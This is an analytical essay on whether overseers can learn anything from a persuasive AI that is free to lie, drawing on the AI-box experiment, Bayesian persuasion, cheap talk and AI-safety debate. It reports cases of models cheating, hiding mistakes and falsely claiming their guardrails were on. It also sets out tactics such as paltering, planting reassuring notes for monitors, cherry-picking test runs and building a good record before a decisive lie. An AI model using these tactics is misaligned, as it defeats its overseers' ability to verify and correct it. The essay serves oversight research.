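# Whether an AI may lie to its overseers, and what its arguments are then worth

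## An AI that argues about safety and is free to lie

AI oversight means deciding what an AI system may do and checking that it stays within those limits. The people or institutions that decide are called overseers, and they act on safety claims, which are statements about whether an AI, or some use of it, is safe. Current AI systems can discuss these claims at length, including the ones that restrict them, and they often argue well. If an AI wrote only what it believed, a good argument from it would give its overseers a reason to reconsider. But an AI that is free to lie can write a good argument for either side, so its overseers learn little from finding one convincing. The more often the AI could have convinced them of something false, the less they learn.

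Suppose a company runs an AI that writes software, moves data and rents computers. Its overseers hold the safety claim "this AI must not act without human approval", and a staff member reads every action the AI proposes before it happens. The AI then sends them a 200-step argument that concludes the claim is mistaken and the approval rule should go. The overseers spend a week on it and find no error, and some who had firmly defended the rule now agree with the AI. They still do not know whether the rule is bad or the AI has just argued skilfully against a good one.

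### The AI-box experiment

People argued about this situation long before any AI could produce it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine themselves locked at home, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years. In one version of the essay, the prisoner does this by giving the masters "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

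Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a test of whether an AI could get itself released just by talking. His mailing-list post, *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), presents the dispute as a conversation. One person wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that a smarter-than-human AI would simply convince them. The first cannot imagine anything the AI could say that would change their mind once they had firmly decided to refuse. The second then proposes a private text chat of at least two hours, in which a human plays the AI and pays the "gatekeeper" $10 if the gatekeeper does not let the AI out.

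Replying to an objector the next day, Yudkowsky said he was arguing against the plan to build an AI and keep it confined "until it convinces us that it's Friendly" (roughly, well disposed towards humanity), which makes persuasion the safety check.

By then Yudkowsky had played the AI twice, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky recalled that the session with McFadzean lasted about four hours, though McFadzean had to listen for only two.

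These games had almost no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat them. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count as a release. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist with logic, illogic or plain refusal. Three of the other rules are directly relevant to the 200-step argument.

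The protocol frees the AI party from "all ethical constraints that usually govern persuasive argument". Lying is therefore part of the game.

The gatekeeper also has no way of knowing whether the AI party has decided to play an honest AI. Even a telephone call outside the game to vouch for the AI's honesty may be another tactic. A participant in *AI box*, an online discussion of a one-sentence version of the game, argued that a friendly AI and an unfriendly one will probably say the same things, because both want to get out. Another guessed that there was a 99% chance that an AI could make a false proof which that participant would accept as true. Overseers who have found no error in 200 steps have the same worry.

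Under the harshest rule, the AI party supplies the result of any test the gatekeeper carries out. A gatekeeper cannot announce that the AI's cancer cure killed the patients unless the AI party says it did, and a gatekeeper who inspects the AI's source code sees whatever the AI party describes. Yudkowsky justifies this by arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. Real overseers can avoid this position by running tests on equipment the AI cannot touch. But the rule does fit any evidence that reaches them through the AI. If the AI ran the tests that its argument cites, the overseers know only what it chose to report.

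The games are weak evidence, and the protocol page describes their results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he did not want readers to decide, after seeing them, that they would have held out. As a result, outsiders cannot tell what worked, or even whether the AI party lied. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He wanted third parties to question a gatekeeper in public before a game, and Yudkowsky promised to suggest it next time. Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two. Five games against hand-picked opponents are too few to give a useful success rate. They are still a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that no words could change their mind, because gatekeepers who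 were just as certain gave in to a human within hours.

### Lies, misleading truths, persuasion and verification

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, in which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to someone with the intention that they believe it. The AI lies if it writes at step 112 that it has never acted without approval when it knows it has done so three times. This is a lie even if nobody believes it. An AI that reports a wrong number in good faith has not lied, because it believes the number is right.

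Some philosophers instead hold that lying involves breaking a guarantee that what one says is true. The encyclopedia entry points out the awkward result that a notoriously dishonest speaker may be unable to lie to people who openly distrust them. Similarly, an AI might never count as lying to overseers who all know it is free to lie, so this definition would remove the problem, while the traditional one would not.

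Deception is broader than lying. To deceive someone is to deliberately cause them to believe something false, so deception, unlike a lie, has to succeed, but it does not require a false statement. Philosophers call a true statement made to mislead a palter. The AI palters if it reports at step 40 that reviewers approved its last 500 requests unchanged, when it deliberately submitted only routine ones. An overseer who checked the truth of each of the 200 steps separately would pass that step. Deception also does not require the speaker to address the person deceived. An AI that expects its overseers to read its working notes can plant a reassuring remark there, much as a criminal who suspects a phone tap can mention a false meeting place.

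Persuasion is changing what a listener believes, whether or not the new belief is true. The AI has persuaded the overseers once they think the approval rule is mistaken, even if the rule is right. Verification is a check that reliably rejects false claims, no matter who makes them or how well they are argued. The overseers verify step 112 if they count the AI's unapproved actions in a complete log that the AI cannot alter, and the eloquence of the other 199 steps doesn't affect that count.

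### Ability, permission and detection

Whether an AI can lie, whether it is allowed to, and whether its overseers can tell are separate questions. A developer can forbid lying in a system that is capable of it, or allow it in a system that lies badly.

Press reports from 2026 bear on whether AI models can deceive their overseers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described agents that took unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation. OpenAI then disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI agents turned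 off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reported an October case close to the AI-box rule about test results, in which OpenAI agents turned off their own safeguards and told researchers that the safeguards were still on.

AI models may be behaving better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a model that cheats less often may still be able to lie about the times it does cheat.

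A false denial can also come from confusion, so incidents like these do not settle whether a model knew that what it said was false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports better evidence. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was permitted to lie. It raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. About 23% of its checkable claims for the theories were plainly false, and that share fell to about 6% when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. These percentages are approximate because another AI system did the fact-checking. A one-sentence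 instruction could hardly have had this effect unless the model could already tell many of its false claims from true ones. It is disputed whether a language model has beliefs in the philosopher's full sense, but for an overseer's purposes, a system is able to lie if it can avoid falsehoods on request and otherwise uses them to convince people.

Without permission to lie, the model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. These results are hopeful, but they are about models that comply, and overseers who fear a lying AI cannot assume that it will comply. Permission to lie also matters when an AI is telling the truth. If everyone knows that it may lie, its honest warnings sound like the gatekeeper's telephone call. Whether an AI should be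 allowed to lie is a moral question as well as a practical one.

Participants' ratings in the experiment would have been a poor guide to which model was misleading them. When the researchers used a GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, participants rated its arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 and its arguments against them at 3.84. They judged the two sides about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after the model had argued for the theory. Part of this may be flattery, since participants had picked theories they half believed and only one side contradicted them. Truth had some advantage among the largest shifts, with 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. But on average, participants moved about as far in either direction.

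Those participants were members of the public in a single conversation. Professional overseers have more time and can call in experts, but they also face a more capable speaker and a much longer argument. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse than the participants did.

### Why an argument against a safety claim is a special case

People do recover from misleading arguments when someone shows them the truth. In the study by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar effect over repeated interactions, in which language models were more persuasive than people paid to persuade, but listeners complied less once the AI's unreliability became apparent. Both kinds of recovery require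 someone to discover the error and the listener to have another interaction afterward.

If an AI's argument against a safety claim wrongly persuades its overseers, they may lose the chance to correct their mistake. If they wrongly keep a rule that they must approve the AI's actions in advance, they lose time on every action but can reconsider the rule next month. If they wrongly drop it, the AI can act before anyone reviews what it does, and it might alter the logs, copy itself to other machines or block the return of the rule. By contrast, if the same AI wrongly persuades them that a certain sorting program is faster than the one the company uses, they lose an afternoon and can find the mistake by timing both programs.

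The AI also has more to gain from this argument. It has no obvious stake in which sorting program the company prefers, but the approval rule can block whatever it is trying to do, so an AI with almost any aim may benefit from the rule's removal. This does not make the argument false, but the overseers would probably have received some argument of this kind whether or not the rule was justified. The AI also loses little if the 200 steps fail, because it can send a different 200 tomorrow, whereas the overseers may be unable to undo a single mistake.

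Overseers could refuse to consider any argument the AI makes against a safety claim, just as Yudkowsky's protocol expressly allows a gatekeeper to say "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out". No lie in those arguments could then mislead them, but some safety claims are mistaken, and the AI may be the first to notice. If the approval rule is delaying urgent security repairs, overseers who no longer read the AI's arguments will find out late, perhaps only after a break-in.

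## What an argument is worth when its author may lie

Overseers who finish the 200-step argument and find it convincing have one new piece of evidence: it convinced them.

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the exact amount by which this should change their minds. Let *t* be the chance that the AI convinces the overseers when the safety claim is false, so that its refutation is right. Let *f* be the chance that it convinces them when the safety claim is true, so that its refutation is wrong. The chance that the claim is false and the AI convinces them is the prior chance that it is false, times *t*. The chance that the claim is true and the AI convinces them anyway is the prior chance that it is true, times *f*. Dividing one product by the other gives the odds that convinced overseers should accept:

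odds that the claim is false, once convinced = odds beforehand × *t*/*f*

Suppose the overseers begin 90% sure that the claim "this AI must not act without human approval" is correct, and the AI argues against it either way. In 1,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 900 and false in 100. If *t* is 0.9, the AI convinces them in 90 of the 100 cases where the claim is false. *f* determines how often it convinces them in the other 900.

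| *f* | *t*/*f* | Cases where the AI rightly convinces them | Cases where it wrongly convinces them | Chance that the claim is false, once convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 90 | 810 | 10% |

When *f* is 0.9, the AI wins nine times out of ten whether it is right or wrong, so the overseers should still put the chance that the claim is false at 10%, as if they had never read the argument. When *f* is 0.05, they should think the claim is probably false, but they would still be wrong a third of the time, which is a high error rate when they may be unable to bring the rule back. If they want to be 95% sure before they drop it, *f* can be at most about 0.005, or one success in every 190 attempts to refute a true claim.

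The overseers can find an argument convincing and still give its conclusion a 17% chance. "Convinced" here means only that they followed the argument, found no error and felt inclined to agree. In setting the 17%, they also allow for how easily a false argument produces the same reaction in them.

### Why more skill can mean less evidence

An honest AI has a low *f* partly because it doesn't argue against the approval rule when it believes the rule is needed. Suppose it wrongly believes the rule is unnecessary in one out of ten cases where the rule is needed, and convinces the overseers in half of those. Then *f* is 0.05. An AI that argues equally well but is willing to lie will argue in all ten cases, so its *f* is 0.5. Even if the two AIs send exactly the same 200 steps, the overseers should be 67% confident that the rule is unnecessary after hearing from the honest AI, and 17% confident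 after hearing from the other.

An AI that argues better tends to convince its overseers more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, so its success can be weaker evidence that it is right. If an AI convinces its overseers 60% of the time when it is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, a successful argument should raise their estimate of the chance that it is right from 10% to 57%. If a more skilful successor raises those rates to 90% and 50%, a successful argument should raise their estimate from 10% to only 17%. Some skills, such as finding a decisive test, make an AI more convincing only when it is right, so they raise *t* alone. But *t* cannot go above 1, so an AI that already convinces its overseers nearly every time it is right can become much more persuasive only by convincing them more often when it is wrong.

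The overseers will rarely know *f*, although experiments with judges give some idea of it. If they think it equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.9, they should use the average, 0.475, which again leaves them at about 17%. Their doubt about *f* loses them most of the benefit they would have had if they knew it was 0.05.

Repeated attempts raise *f* too. An AI that wins with 5% of its false refutations has a better than even chance of winning at least once in 14 independent tries. Someone who hears only about the win, not the earlier failures, should use a ratio of about 2 instead of 18.

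### Soundness and completeness

Verification means keeping *f* low whatever the speaker does. A check that does this is sound, meaning it almost never accepts a false claim. A check is complete if an honest speaker with a true claim can get it accepted, which keeps *t* high. Here the claim is the AI's own, that the approval rule is unnecessary. A committee that rejects every argument is perfectly sound but useless, since *t* and *f* are both zero, and a committee that accepts every argument is complete but just as useless.

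"Whatever the speaker does" is a demanding condition, because soundness depends on the worst speaker the overseers could face. Suppose they had practised on 500 false refutations by last year's AI and accepted ten, so that their *f* against that AI was 2%. A newer AI, or the same one trying harder, might find a kind of argument that they accept every time. Counting the AI's unapproved actions in an unalterable log is sound even against the worst speaker.

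### Cheap talk

So far *f* has been a fixed number. In practice the AI chooses its argument based on how it expects the overseers to react, and the overseers can take that into account. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1980s by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own.

The listener is worst off in cheap talk, where the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can check none of it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker who privately knows a number and a listener who must act on it. They found that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in.

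*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) restates a standard example about reporting a number. Here, let that number be the right amount of freedom for the AI, from 0 (a human must approve everything) to 1 (nothing needs approval), with all values equally likely. The overseers want to grant exactly the right amount, and the AI wants 0.1 more. If the overseers believed precise figures, an AI that should get 0.3 would report 0.4, so they cannot take precise figures at face value.

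The overseers can still learn something if the AI uses only two words, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. They respond with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the true value is exactly 0.3, the AI would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 the response to "high", so it has no reason to misreport. A smaller bias allows more ranges, which give the overseers more precise information. Once the bias reaches 0.25, they learn nothing.

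An AI that wants the approval rule dropped in every case is well past that limit. If some message made the overseers more willing to drop the rule, the AI would send it whether or not the rule was needed. Then *t* equals *f*, and the overseers are in the bottom row of the table.

Overseers can check parts of a real argument, so it is not pure cheap talk. The result applies to the parts they must take on the AI's word.

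### What a ban on lying gains

Now suppose the speaker may be vague or silent but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose box holds between zero and 100 apples. If the seller says "there are at least six apples in the box", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that a statement allows, the seller does best by telling them the exact number.

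Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. Even with a large conflict of interest, a listener learns everything from a speaker who cannot lie, whereas the same conflict makes cheap talk, in which the speaker can lie freely, uninformative.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Grossman considered only statements that anyone can check for free after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond, and excluded claims like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". An AI's statement that it has no plans to copy itself is more like the doctor's claim than a claim about a diamond's weight.

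Milgrom's buyer can also detect when the salesman is holding something back, so she can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Silence is harder to interpret when the buyer can't do this. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive and who announces good results but keeps quiet about bad ones, so buyers cannot tell bad news from no news. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some software has a dangerous flaw, and a 50% chance that the AI has looked for it. If the AI speaks up only when it finds the software clean, its silence should raise the overseers' estimate of a flaw from 20% to 33%. If they knew that the AI had looked, they could be certain from its silence that the flaw was there.

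The listener's time also matters. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. Suppose overseers can read 20 of an AI's 1,000 test runs and the AI picks which ones. It can show them 20 clean runs whether 950 were clean or only 500. Milgrom's buyer expects this and assumes that nothing left out was better than the worst item shown, so the salesman doesn't fool her, but she still doesn't know how bad the rest is. If the overseers drew the 20 runs at random, all 20 would be clean about 35% of the time if 950 of the 1,000 were clean, and less than one time in a million if only 500 were. The AI tells no lie in either procedure, so the difference comes from who chooses the runs.

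### When lying has a price

Most speakers fall between lying freely and being unable to lie. In Kartik's model, each lie brings the speaker a loss that grows faster than the size of the lie. The loss might come from a penalty after an audit, the effort of faking records, or a dislike of lying.

The result is inflation, in which almost every speaker exaggerates and the listener, expecting this, discounts what she hears. She is not systematically deceived, but the speaker can't just stop exaggerating, because she would discount the plain truth too. An honest AI has the same problem if its overseers expect exaggeration.

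Nobody can claim more than 1, so speakers near the top of the scale all make that claim and the listener cannot tell them apart. In Kartik's main example, where *b* is the speaker's bias and *k* is the severity of the penalty for lying, the listener can at best work out the exact truth for values below 1 − (*b*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*k*/*b*)). That is the lowest 37% of the scale when *k* equals *b*, and the lowest 90% when *k* is ten times *b*. Even a small penalty can help. At a bias of 0.3, the listener learns nothing if lying carries no penalty, but in the equilibria that Kartik studied the listener learns something as soon as *k* exceeds 0.05.

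Overseers could therefore learn more from an AI's statements by auditing some of them and penalising the lies. This would help least in the most important case, when an AI argues for exemption from the approval rule. A penalty works only if it can still affect the AI, and an AI that wins the exemption may be beyond the reach of any later audit.

### Honest reports of tests that the speaker chose

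*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether a speaker can manipulate a fully rational listener without lying or hiding anything. The speaker is a prosecutor who must report the full result of an investigation but decides what to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows all this, and also knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

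An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 3/7 of the innocent, which is another 30. A judge who sees this result knows that the odds of guilt are even, and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, even though she knows that 70 in 100 are innocent.

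In the terms used above, *t* is 1 and *f* is 3/7. The prosecutor has made *f* as high as possible while still getting the judge to convict. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right 70 times in 100. With it, she convicts 60 people, 30 of them correctly, and correctly acquits the other 40, so she is still right 70 times in 100.

An AI that designs the tests of its own safety is in the prosecutor's position, even if it reports every result faithfully. Suppose overseers are 90% sure that the approval rule is needed, but would drop it if they came to think there was a 50% chance it was unnecessary. In 1,000 such cases, the rule would be unnecessary in 100. The AI could pick a test that gives the go-ahead in all of those and in another 100 where the rule is needed. If the overseers had to be 95% sure that the rule was unnecessary,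 the AI could get them to drop it wrongly in at most about five cases. A strict standard of proof is a good defence here if the overseers know how the test works.

That is a large proviso, because the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows exactly how often the investigation would incriminate an innocent person. The economist Karthik Tadepalli saw that the model is relevant to persuasive AI but doubted, in *Bayesian persuasion*, that anyone could define the set of possible states of the world in most real cases. Overseers who cannot list the ways an AI might be dangerous can hardly work out how often a dangerous one would pass.

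Overseers also cannot work out how often an AI is right from their own past decisions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a court that convicts 40% of defendants. If prosecutors like this one obtained all the convictions, half of those convicted were guilty and none of those acquitted were, so only 20% of defendants were guilty. Similarly, overseers who have accepted 40% of an AI's arguments should not conclude that the AI was right 40% of the time.

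### Filtered evidence

A speaker who cannot lie and did not design the tests can still choose which true facts to mention. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer makes only true statements, for instance that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If each statement is valid evidence, the arguer seems able to make a careful listener believe almost anything.

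The essay resolves this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports truthfully that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the chance of a heads-biased coin could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Some arithmetic bears this out:

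- If the speaker had settled on those three flips before seeing any results, the chance is 89%.
- If the speaker always reports three heads whenever there are that many, it is 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head and leaves out every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6%.

The listener therefore has to ask what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. Suppose a game-show host opens an empty door and offers the contestant a chance to switch. If the host makes this offer only to contestants who have already picked the prize, the offer is a reason to stay put. An AI's argument could work the same way. If the AI argues only against rules that actually stop it from doing something, and those are mostly the rules that the overseers need, then *f* is higher than *t*, and a convincing argument against a rule is evidence for keeping it.

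Yudkowsky wrote in a comment under the essay that a listener's belief should rise with every good point in such a speech, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more. This correction is useful against a human salesman, but it helps less against an AI that could have continued to step 400 whichever side it was arguing.

None of this justifies ignoring every argument from a biased source. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using the fact that evidence was filtered as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes. Overseers who already know the best case for the approval rule have no reason to imagine further unseen facts in its favour, so they should give full weight to a new fact against it. They should be most careful when they are new to a question and have heard only one side. Courts deal with this problem by hearing both sides,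 an approach that AI researchers have adopted under the name "debate".

### Learned helplessness about arguments

Someone who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in some field may do best to stop listening to them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong.

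In effect, Alexander had measured *f* for ancient history and found it close to *t*. The essay reaches the conclusion in the bottom row of the table, that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, readers should ignore how convincing they sound and keep their prior. For Alexander, that meant accepting the view of professional archaeologists.

Overseers could try the same experiment by asking the AI to argue for several incompatible conclusions about the approval rule and counting how many of the arguments convince them. If many do, that would be good evidence that they should not trust their own reaction. Finding few convincing would be much weaker evidence that they can trust it, because an AI that wants them to believe its real argument has a motive to make the test arguments bad.

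*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* admits that refusing to be persuaded by arguments has a drawback. The people who still take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. If the overseers' 90% confidence in the rule is well judged, there is still a one in ten chance that the rule is a mistake, and no argument will ever correct it. The essay describes a better policy among responsible doctors, who ignore an exciting new finding at first but will change their minds once a long series of studies has confirmed it.

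### Does an argument stand on its merits?

A natural objection is that paying attention to the speaker is a fallacy. An argument is good or bad whoever makes it, so a liar's correct proof is still correct. On this view, the overseers should ignore who wrote the argument and read the 200 steps.

This is right to the extent that the overseers can check the steps. If they can confirm every premise and inference themselves, *f* is close to zero for any author, and the AI's motives don't affect the calculation. They would be wrong to reject a step they have confirmed just because an AI wrote it.

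Suppose the overseers can check 190 of an argument's 200 steps perfectly and the other ten not at all, perhaps because those depend on data that only the AI has seen. If an honest author makes one mistake, it will fall among those ten steps about one time in twenty. A liar who needs one false step will put it there every time. So the same text, with the same 190 steps confirmed, deserves much more trust if its author is honest. The overseers can judge the steps they checked on their merits, but they use what they know about the author to estimate how sound the other ten are.

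A reader cannot judge all of those merits from the text. Each of the 200 steps could be true and the conclusion still false, because the AI left out a fact that would have overturned it. Checking each step more carefully will not reveal that fact.

### How a good record helps a later lie

Overseers who cannot check a statement often judge it by the speaker's record. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI has given a long run of surprising but correct advice. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and emergency repairs then cost the state $40 million. Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. This report looks just like the accurate ones, so the politician has no particular reason to doubt it.

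A good record is evidence against some kinds of liar. Suppose overseers think there is a 60% chance that their AI is honest, a 20% chance that it is a careless liar, which lies in 5% of its statements, and a 20% chance that it is a patient liar, which tells the truth until a lie would gain it a great deal. They check 100 of its statements and find all of them true. A careless liar would pass this check less than 1% of the time, so the overseers can almost rule out that possibility. But an honest AI and a patient liar would both be certain to pass. The chance that the AI is honest therefore rises from 60% to 75%, and the chance that it is a patient liar also rises, from 20% to 25%.

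The AI's 100 true statements were about matters on which a lie would have gained it little, so they are weak evidence of its honesty about the approval rule, where a lie would gain it a lot. Overseers who treat the record as a general error rate, and conclude that the AI misleads them about 1% of the time, would use an *f* of about 0.009 for its argument against the rule and end up 92% sure that the rule is a mistake. If they account for the 25% chance that the AI is a patient liar, *f* is at least 0.225, and they should be no more than 31% sure. Both calculations assume that the AI persuades them nine times out of ten whenever it argues.

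Apparent confirmation can make this worse. In the essay, six other sources back up the report about the adviser, but all of them trace back in some way to the same AI. Six independent sources, each twice as likely to make the accusation if it were true as if it were false, would together multiply the odds by 64 and raise a 10% suspicion to 88%. If all six only repeat the AI, together they multiply the odds by two, and the suspicion should rise only to 18%.

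A speaker with a reputation can lose it by lying, so reputation works like one of Kartik's lying costs. A stock analyst who hopes to keep clients for years has a reason not to exaggerate today. The AI has the same reason as long as it needs the overseers' trust to act, and that need ends when they drop the approval rule.

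## Debate with a second AI rewarded for exposing lies

An AI that will soon no longer need its overseers' trust has little reason to protect its reputation, but a second AI can still have a reason to expose it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to create that reason by training two AIs against each other in a game:

1. Both AIs, the debaters, receive the same question.
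2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won. The judge is a person, or a model that imitates people's verdicts when there are too many debates for people to read.
5. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Suppose two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped as soon as they felt sure might have picked Bali before hearing about the passport, or Alaska before hearing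 about the express service. If the first debater switches to Hawaii, it loses, because it has given up on Alaska.

Either debater may well be lying, and the design relies on the other to expose the lie in order to win. But neither has to lie, because both are free to choose the true answer. Experiments often assign each debater an answer instead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the debaters were told to defend their assigned statement and never concede. The debater arguing for the true answer is then called honest, and the one arguing for a false answer is called dishonest.

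### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies will usually lose to an equally capable one that tells the truth, and training should push both towards honesty.

Irving and colleagues use a photograph to illustrate why lying in a debate might be harder than refuting a lie. Both debaters can see the photograph but the judge cannot, and each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater says the photograph shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle contains its green eye. The dishonest debater, who has claimed it is a dog, can't admit that the eye is there, so it says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits the dishonest debater to further claims about the picture,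 until one of them concerns a single pixel that the judge can look at. The researchers played this game informally with human debaters and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, could see only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name its false digit in advance and could adapt its story during the game. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tests debate against selective evidence but not against outright lies.

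Irving and colleagues call it an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. This assumption could easily fail for arguments in words, where refuting a one-sentence lie may take an hour. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the experimental results so far as mixed. It found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what the critic said.

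### What a judge can settle: NP and PSPACE

The case for debate also has a mathematical part, from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. In this part, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which a single AI can prove every "yes" to this judge in writing. The proof is quick to check, though it may be very hard to find. For example, the AI can prove that 500 wedding guests can sit at 50 tables with no two enemies together by producing a seating plan, which the judge checks table by table. If no such plan exists, there may be no short proof of that.

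A judge of an ideal debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go with a limit on the number of moves.

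The first player in a game can force a win if it has an opening move after which it can answer every possible reply, and every reply after that, and still finish ahead. These possibilities form a tree with far too many branches for anyone to examine. But if two perfect players play a single game, the first player will win it if a win can be forced, and a novice can confirm the result by counting the score. A debate has the same structure, with statements in place of moves. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of arguments and replies, but the judge checks only the path the debaters took through it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the underlying mathematics to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981.

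Counting prime numbers shows how the path gets short. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. It must then say how many there are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is false, and the opponent picks a false one. The debater splits that half in the same way. After at most 20 splits, the two are arguing about a single number. The judge can settle the debate by checking the sums and testing whether that number is prime, without counting all the primes.

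The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If the range covered all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate would take only about 1,000 splits, but no computer could do the counting the opponent needs to find the wrong half. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they will miss some errors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2018 rules fail against obfuscated arguments, whose fatal error neither debater can feasibly locate, and researchers have since designed other rules to deal with them.

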